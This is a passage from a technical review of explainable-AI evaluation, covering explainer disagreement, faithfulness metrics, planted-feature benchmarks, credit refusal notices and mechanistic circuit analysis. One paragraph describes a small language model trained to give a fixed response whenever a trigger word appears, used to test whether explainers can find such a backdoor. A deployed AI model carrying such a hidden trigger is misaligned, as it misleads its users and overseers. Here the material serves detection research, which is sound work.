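More consistent answers scored lower on this test. The rank correlation between consistency and the share of causal concepts was −0.466 across 900 pairs of model and question, and was negative for all six models. Correct answers also scored lower (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. MedGemma and MiniMax-M2.5, for example, agreed on 94% of answers but about 9% of concepts.

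Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all incomplete signs of a faithful explanation. That seems right, but some of their figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. Answers varied even when the researchers repeated a question without removing anything. Average consistency over the ten runs ranged from 73% to 96% across models, and the formula for the share of causal concepts doesn't correct for this. If a model gives its usual answer in only 70% of runs, about 30% of its concepts would be counted as causal even if none of them mattered. Unstable answers therefore get higher scores by chance, which could produce much of the negative correlation. It could also explain part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers if the incorrect ones were less stable.

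The study's worked example suggests that this problem is real. GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a heart defect, and the test counted three of the five concepts as causal. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses that don't appear in the printed summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The model also changed its answer after one of three rewordings that kept the clinical details.

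The most consistent answers had very low scores. For MiniMax-M2.5, about 4% of concepts passed when its answers were at least 95% consistent. Chance can't explain these scores, since random changes only raise them, but redundant clues could. If a question contains four clues to the same diagnosis, a model might use all four and still give the same answer after losing any one. "Good" was a backup of this kind in Camburu's film-review program. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that other clues may remain after they remove a term, and that their score can be too low or too high for this and other reasons.

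The small overlap between models is also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked one model the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, depending on the model. Different models therefore shared about as many concepts with each other as a single model's repeated answers did. Some of the mismatch between models may come from wording, and the mismatch doesn't show that they reasoned differently.

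The study does establish that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Bolla and colleagues suggest checking that models agree on both. This would be a stricter test, but models that share a bias could still pass it. Models that learned from the same medical texts may give the same textbook reasons for a diagnosis, whether or not those reasons affected their answers.

### What disagreement does show

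Agreement among explanations can't prove that they are right. But if two members of an ensemble make incompatible claims about the same model, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent.

Disagreement also sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose two programs calculate the same SHAP value, with the same baseline and the same way of filling in unknown features, and return 7 and 13 percentage points for debt. Whatever the true value is, at least one program is off by 3 points or more. For larger ensembles, the error decomposition shows that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their variance. If three programs returned 4, 7 and 13 for the same value, their variance would be 14, so their root-mean-square error would be at least 3.7 points. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error, because three programs that all return 7 could all be off by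 20 points.

The proof requires that the claims contradict each other. Many of the disagreements researchers have counted are between explanations that describe different quantities or different models, so they don't show that any explanation is false.

Even a real contradiction doesn't show which member of the ensemble is wrong, and a majority vote may favor an incorrect explanation. Similarly, if two of three programs use the same faulty library, the third may be the only one that is right.

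## Can faithfulness tests pick out the right explanation?

When two explanations contradict each other, an analyst can test both on the model to try to find the wrong one. A faithfulness test changes the input, the training data or the model itself, and checks whether the result fits the explanation. Many such tests exist. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

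### Deleting and inserting features

Rieger and Hansen's test on photographs was a form of *deletion*, in which the tester replaces features one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. *Insertion*, which Mahlau and Nolde also used, starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the top-ranked features first, so the score should rise quickly.

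Both tests assume that features matter one at a time. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this assumption fails when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. Deleting the bankruptcy doesn't change the refusal, because the missed payment is enough to cause it. Whichever feature comes first in the explanation therefore appears useless in the test.

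The tests also assume that replacing a feature's value removes its information and does nothing else. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to score more than 15 explainers on one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They tried many kinds of replacement, such as zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the explainers depended heavily on which one they used.

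This happens even with a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 6)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the prediction by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 6, so the best explanation under this test ranks $x_2$ first, as gradient times input does. But adding noise to $x_1$ changes the prediction three times as much as adding the same noise to $x_2$, so the best explanation under a noise test ranks $x_1$ first, as the gradient does. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, replacement with zeros favours gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, while uniform noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. Han and colleagues found the same split in their experiment on life expectancy.

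Insertion gave steadier rankings, but probably for a bad reason. About 80% of an insertion score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data. Picard and colleagues think insertion favours explanations that make the picture look natural again in the fewest steps. None of the usual replacements both removed information and kept the images natural. With most of them, the network still confidently recognised some object in an image made only of replacement values. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a replacement image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This replacement balances removing information and keeping images natural better than the usual ones do, though a tester still has to accept those two criteria.

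### Infidelity

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast of what will happen if the input changes:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the resulting drop in the prediction according to the attribution, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. A score of 0 is perfect.

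In the earlier linear model, each $1,000 of debt adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and the applicant owes $80,000. If $I$ is a cut of $10,000, the risk falls by 2 points. Multiplying the gradient, 0.2 per $1,000, by 10 gives exactly that drop. SHAP with a zero baseline gives debt 16 points, which the formula also multiplies by 10, giving a predicted drop of 160 points. Decker and colleagues chose their explainers' weights to minimise a version of infidelity that adds up the scores of the altered features without multiplying them by the size of the change. If the tester removes the whole debt, SHAP has no error under that version and the gradient is off by 15.8 points, so the two versions of infidelity favour opposite explanations.

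The result also depends on which changes the tester tries. If the predicted risk levels off above $50,000 of debt, small cuts to this applicant's debt don't change the prediction, and an attribution of zero correctly predicts their effect. It would be wrong for a cut of $60,000, which brings the debt below $50,000 and lowers the predicted risk.

### Removing features and retraining

Deleting features may lower a model's score only because the altered input is unlike the data the model was trained on. To rule this out, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well and train a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features were important. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the drop, because the new model was trained on data with the same features removed.

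But the test now concerns a different model. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only $x_1$, on data where $x_2$ predicts the outcome equally well. When retrained without $x_1$, the model switches to $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so the test rejects the correct explanation. The same would happen with the bank's two records of income. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which matters for the Rashomon set, but it doesn't show which record the bank's model used.

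### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations change when a model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. They computed a heatmap for a trained image classifier, randomized the weights of its top layer, and computed the heatmap again. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on, until no learned weights remained. They assumed that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone.

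The heatmaps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed even when every layer was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation. But someone who looked only at the pictures could easily have missed that randomisation had scrambled the signs almost at once. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero.

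In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the labels were now unrelated to the digit shown.

These results affect how to interpret two earlier findings. Guided Backpropagation was the best single explainer on ResNet50 in Rieger and Hansen's experiment, and the most stable one on VGG16 in Decker and colleagues'. An explainer that mostly traces edges would be stable under small changes to a picture, regardless of how the network uses those edges.

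### Rejecting one explanation does not confirm another

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that one can reject an explainer for a task if its output stays the same under a change that matters for that task. Passing this test does not show that the explainer is right, because an explainer can respond to the model's weights and still be wrong about the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that an explainer that returned fresh random noise each time would get one of the best possible scores on a common randomisation test. The test compares heatmaps before and after randomisation by measuring how the pixels in each patch vary together. Lower similarity counts as better, and random noise doesn't vary together with anything. This may partly explain why the gradient, which is noisy in deep networks, does so well.

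Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers pass on no information about the surface of a lake, the surface can't affect the output, so it should get a score near zero whether the upper layers are trained or random. In networks with connections that skip layers, much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer, so the output itself may change only partly.

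They then compared weight randomisation with a deletion test that replaces patches of a picture with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation test, but it clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the deletion test. So a tester who relied only on randomisation would drop the explainer that did better on deletion.

A method that fails a faithfulness test on one task may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks because its heatmaps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Its original failure still matters for the networks where it occurred, because a heatmap that looks the same with or without the trained weights can't show what the network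 learned.

Rejecting one explainer also gives little support to the others. If an analyst drops Guided Backpropagation from an ensemble of five, the other four become much more credible only if there was already good reason to think that one of the five was right.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

All these tests lack a known right answer. Researchers can create one by planting a feature in the data, but this is easy to do badly, because a model doesn't necessarily use every useful feature. Zhou and colleagues describe X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of each image. A model could use the timestamp to detect cancer, but it could also ignore the timestamp and rely on medical signs, in which case an explanation that highlighted the timestamp would be wrong.

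An earlier benchmark had this flaw. It used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds perfectly matched the label, and the background counted as the correct explanation. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could also classify them accurately from the animal alone.

Their solution is to make the original picture useless, in two steps:

1. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that relies only on the original picture can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, it can only guess.
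2. Alter the picture according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every picture in one class.

A model that is reliably more accurate than the limit must be using the alteration. Zhou and colleagues had 100 test pictures for each of two bird species. A model that could only guess would have about a $10^{-44}$ chance of getting at least 190 of the 200 right, so guessing can't realistically explain an accuracy of 95%.

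If only one class has watermarks, a model can recognise the other class by the absence of a watermark in the corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to the corner as correct in both classes.

They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species, using five kinds of alteration: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all of the attribution should have gone to the altered region, but none of the five explainers managed this consistently. SHAP did best, giving the region 69% of the attribution on average when it covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. The explainers were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence.

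SHAP also assigned more importance to visible watermarks than to faint ones, even though the networks relied on both. This is a problem because people mostly need explainers to find artefacts they haven't noticed.

Attention weights did worse in a similar test on beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. They made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention.

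The inference from accuracy is strong, but it concerns the model's performance over the whole test set. A network might also react slightly to a bird's feathers without this ever changing its predicted label, and the gradient would correctly reflect this. An explainer can therefore score low on this test without having miscalculated, though a low score does show that it is a poor tool for finding artefacts, which is what many people want it for. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that must use a known feature, and checking that the explainer finds that feature, before explaining a real model.

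### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks are designed to specify the right answer for every feature. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small networks by hand, each computing a known function, and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. All the explainers did well on weighted sums, but they did worse when features interacted or the output jumped.

In one task, where some features cancel the effects of others, an explainer's rank on handwritten networks was a poor guide to its rank on trained ones. On the handwritten networks, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175, about three times that of a sampling version of SHAP (0.055). On the trained networks, their errors were about the same, at 0.060 and 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handwritten design pushes gradients to zero at a few points, while training spreads the cancellation over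 many units. The trained networks also learned the function imperfectly, so part of the error measured on them may come from the network rather than the explainer.

They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Removing one word at a time identified the trigger perfectly, scoring 1.00. The sampling version of SHAP scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The explainers ranked in the same order on a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, but all scored below 0.08. Real prompts seldom contain a single word that determines the response, so the lower scores may be closer to what users can expect.

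Planted cases are good at catching faults in software. In one test, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a popular software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After they fixed it, the error fell to zero.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine explainers on silhouettes of birds, sequences of numbers made from the birds' outlines, and tables. They defined the true importance of a part as the drop in the model's output when they removed it. They included pictures with missing parts in the training data so that removing a part would not produce a picture unlike those the model was trained on. No explainer did well on all three types of data.

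On tabular data, the plain gradient appeared far more accurate than the other explainers, with a similarity to the truth of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for KernelSHAP. But the benchmark "removed" a feature by lowering it one step on a 100-step scale, and the gradient measures almost exactly the effect of such a small change. If the benchmark had set each feature to zero instead, explainers with a zero baseline would probably have done better.

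The rankings on the silhouettes also depend heavily on the scoring. LIME had the lowest similarity score of six explainers, 0.29. But it came first, with 0.93, on a measure of how well a heatmap separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say their benchmarks complement tests on real applications and do not replace them.

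*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested explainers on tabular data and also found that none was consistently best. It warns against choosing one by reputation, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. Failing an easy test with a planted feature, such as a watermark, is a good reason to distrust an explainer, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor. An ordinary model may rely on dozens of weak, overlapping features, and nobody has shown that an explainer that finds a watermark is more likely to find those.

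### The measures disagree too

Without planted features, analysts have to rely on faithfulness measures, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures. The explainer that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another.

At a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, reported the same problem for tables of data. They compared three measures on five datasets:

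- *Prediction gap* changes the top $k$ features and records how far the prediction moves.
- *Ablation* changes the features in order of importance and tracks how fast the model's performance drops.
- *Bottleneck distance* compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others and prefers the set that is closest to the rest.

The measures' rankings of the explanations showed little agreement. To see which measure was at fault, Barr and colleagues took correct explanations of a simple model and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. A good measure's score should get steadily worse as more explanations are misplaced, but only ablation's did. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance rewards agreement, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably favor a bad one.

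The prediction gap's rankings also depended on its settings. On a dataset of emails, Barr and colleagues compared several baselines for Integrated Gradients. One baseline ranked first when $k$ was 11 or less, another when it was between 12 and 41, and a third above that. With one kind of noise, the prediction gap ranked random numbers above a real explanation.

Explanations in words have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to the explanations that four language models gave for their answers. On one set of questions, the measures disagreed 48% of the time on average about whether an explanation was faithful, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across the models.

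### An explanation has to claim something

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a reason this keeps happening. A test of accuracy needs a definite claim, and a list of numbers isn't one. The numbers could be a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, or they could mean that the top features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction would not hold without them.

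They prove that these readings can conflict, using a model with four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three attributions. The first test, infidelity, switches off single features. The other two tests use only each attribution's two top-ranked features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two stay on (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two go off (higher is better) |
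|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The first gives the exact effect of changing each feature by itself, but its top two features alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points because the model's features interact. The table contains no measurement error, so better measurement can't settle which attribution is the most faithful.

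Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight common measures in this form. In their view, the measures all treat faithfulness as the truth of a claim about the model's behaviour, but they differ in which claim they test.

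This fits the evidence from deletion and infidelity well, but the shared idea comes partly from their choice of measures. Their framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out retraining and the view that an explanation must match the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues mention that view as a possible rival idea of faithfulness, and someone who holds it would not accept that the disagreement is only about which claim to test.

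### Measures of measures

An analyst who can't decide between SHAP and the gradient might pick the one with the better faithfulness score. But different measures of faithfulness favour different explainers, so the analyst also needs a reason to choose one measure over another.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tries to supply one with a measure of measures. The *diagnosticity* of a measure $F$ is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

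$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ that the measure ranks it higher. To calculate this, one has to know which explanation is more faithful, and that was the original problem. As *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) explains, the study gets around this by treating random explanations as unfaithful and the output of real explainers as faithful. A measure that can't tell an explainer from random numbers is surely useless. But one that can may still be unable to choose between SHAP and the gradient, since both are better than random numbers.

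Planted ground truth only partly avoids the regress. Zhou and colleagues can prove that their networks use the watermark, regardless of the measure used. But a benchmark that assigns an exact importance to every feature first needs a definition of importance, and that definition can decide which explanation scores best, as the one-step change that favoured the gradient shows.

### Letting the use choose the measure

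Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which measure is chosen. This would end the regress, because the choice would not depend on another measure. Their example is the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons in a notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". The notices are also supposed to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

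Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a method for choosing the reasons given in the notice. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask which of these steps the notice's purpose can justify.

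The purpose of a refusal notice largely determines which baseline to use. The notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so the applicant should be compared with someone who narrowly qualified. The official interpretation gives a similar example, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

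The purpose doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
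| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries, even though changing either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking factors by the last column would leave out any two factors that are each enough for the same penalty, because changing only one of them wouldn't remove it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking to use. That choice now depends on what a notice should do for applicants, which lenders and regulators can debate without another score.

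If an explanation's intended use is specific enough to determine which faithfulness measure to use, it may also make the attribution unnecessary. For example, if a notice should list the factors whose correction would help this applicant most, the bank can change each of the four factors in turn and rerun its model. If that would take too many runs, the analyst can do this for a sample of cases and check how often the attribution gives the same answer.

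## Does looking inside the network settle it?

Most faithfulness tests change only a model's input, but a bank that owns its model can also change the numbers inside it while it runs. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the algorithms that neural networks learn. Researchers in this field hope that such experiments can show how a network reaches its answer, and so settle disputes that attributions leave unresolved.

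### Circuits and interventions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each *neuron* combines numbers from earlier layers into a new one, its *activation*. In a transformer, researchers often study two larger kinds of component. Attention heads move information between words, and MLP blocks process the information at each word. A *circuit* is the set of internal components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour.

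Researchers often study *indirect object identification*, in which a language model reads "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom gave the book to" and should continue with "Anna". To find the components that matter, they interfere with them. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input (*resampling*).

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes *activation patching*, which takes three runs of the network. The network first processes the original sentence, then an altered one that lacks the clue, for instance with a third name in place of the second "Tom". In the third run, the network processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other sentence's run. If an activation from the altered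 sentence spoils the answer to the original, the network needed that component. If an activation from the original sentence restores the answer to the altered one, that component alone carries enough information to restore it.

These methods start with the network, and the researcher still has to work out what each part of the circuit computes. *Causal alignment* starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for parts of the network that behave like its steps. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A candidate algorithm computes $p$ (at least one input is 1) and $q$ (the inputs are not both 1), and returns 1 if both are true. The researcher suspects that neuron $h$ stores $p$.

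For the input (1, 0), the algorithm returns 1. If someone overwrites $p$ with its value for the input (0, 0), which is 0, the algorithm returns 0. The researcher then does the same to the network, copying the activation of $h$ from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0), and checks whether the output also falls to 0. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the algorithm $A$ and the network $N$ agree:

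$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[A_{p \leftarrow p(s)}(b) = N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the input whose run the researcher alters, $s$ is the input that supplies the new value, and $n$ is the number of possible inputs. A score of 1 means perfect alignment.

### Two routes to one refusal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the turn to internal experiments with the arrival of brain imaging in psychology. In both fields, many explanations fit the same inputs and outputs, so researchers looked inside for evidence that could tell the explanations apart. A network is much easier to experiment on than a brain, because researchers can set any activation to any value and run the network again.

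Looking inside the network may not settle the disagreement, because the network may contain several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself. Suppose a small network refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy. Two neurons, A and B, each output 1 if the person has a past bankruptcy and 0 otherwise, and the network refuses if either outputs 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone reproduces every decision, as do B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Since the two neurons play identical roles, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

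The researcher can settle this case with one more kind of experiment, setting one neuron at a time to 1 for an applicant without a bankruptcy. When A is set to 1, the network refuses, but the circuit containing only B predicts an approval. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons is left. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from which this example is adapted, calls an explanatory task *identifiable* if exactly one candidate fits best. This task became identifiable once the researcher added these two interventions.

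### Thousands of explanations of one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, computed XOR perfectly. They tried every possible circuit in it, testing each by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still made no errors. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

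They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. An analyst who had tested just one algorithm would have found a perfect alignment and might well have stopped there.

Some of these explanations are nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. In half of them, one neuron is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer receives both values. If activations above 0.777 count as 1, that neuron could be read as an OR gate or as a copy of the first neuron. These readings differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which no input produces.

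Other readings conflict. If only activations above 0.987 count as 1, the same neuron counts as 1 when exactly one input is 1 and as 0 otherwise, so the network has computed XOR a layer earlier. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of truly different explanations, but the analyst still has to choose between explanations that place the same step in different parts of the network.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the two layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The counts are underestimates because the larger networks had too many circuits to test them all.

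Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network trained on more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer alternative routes to the same output. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the two trends give no clear prediction for them.

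The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that such networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

### Twelve neurons in a language model

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an example of removing neurons from a language model with 32 billion parameters. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of only 12 neurons, and tested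 all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each group.

The first experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect also appeared on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

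Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and nothing in the results suggests that the neurons held information about any particular city. Ablating a neuron, like removing an input feature, therefore requires choosing a baseline, and here two common choices led to opposite conclusions.

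The second experiment followed the *Lion King* example more closely. Yavuz asked three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba", into the run on the full question. In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer began with the intermediate step instead of the final answer. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

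Changing a model's preferred answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets that changed the answer had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

Such subsets need not be separate mechanisms like neurons A and B. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.6. Any six reduce it by 3.6, so either half of the group changes the answer, even though all 12 contribute to a single sum. Yavuz's data fit this account fairly well. The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, and non-overlapping subsets were much more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between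 small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is only suggestive.

These experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model in the second. They also test only subsets of the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, so other neurons might produce the same change. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

### What two analysts would file

This ambiguity matters in practice under the European Union's AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems must file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence, though neither provision requires a description of circuits. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts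 would file the same account.

Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using the indirect object identification task. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to ablate them, how to alter the sentences and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. In more than half of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

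If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs with different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This share was 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is located mainly in early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is located mainly in late layers and in few components. Counting all the statements, about 42% of pairs contained one early-layer account and one late-layer account.

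Mahale proposes that providers file a statement only if it holds for a large majority of defensible choices, with 80% as the lowest acceptable threshold. The most common statement reached about half that threshold. Even a statement that passed could reflect a shared bias.

The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but standardising it still left 59.4% of pairs in conflict. The share fell to 27.1% under the strictest controls, when Mahale dropped the number of components from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size.

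That large drop suggests much of the headline figure comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. About a third of the circuits had ten connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000 of the network's 32,491. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement. Small circuits averaged 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing between the two names, while large ones averaged 95%. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that can't do the task.

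Mahale's figures for each size imply that ten-connection circuits also account for about 87% of the conflicts that remain when only circuits of equal size are compared. But circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections still disagreed with others of the same size more than half the time.

The circuits did carry information about the model. At equal size, 27.5% of pairs conflicted, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen sets of connections. These figures use the version of the statement that includes the number of components. The study covers one small model, one task and one software library. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but had not yet run it.

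### Different circuits, one computation

All these counts treat different circuits as different explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this can be a mistake. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the first few again, and must produce the word that followed them the first time. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

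The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this didn't show that the models handled the words differently. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between word groups also gave no sign that the models treated the groups differently.

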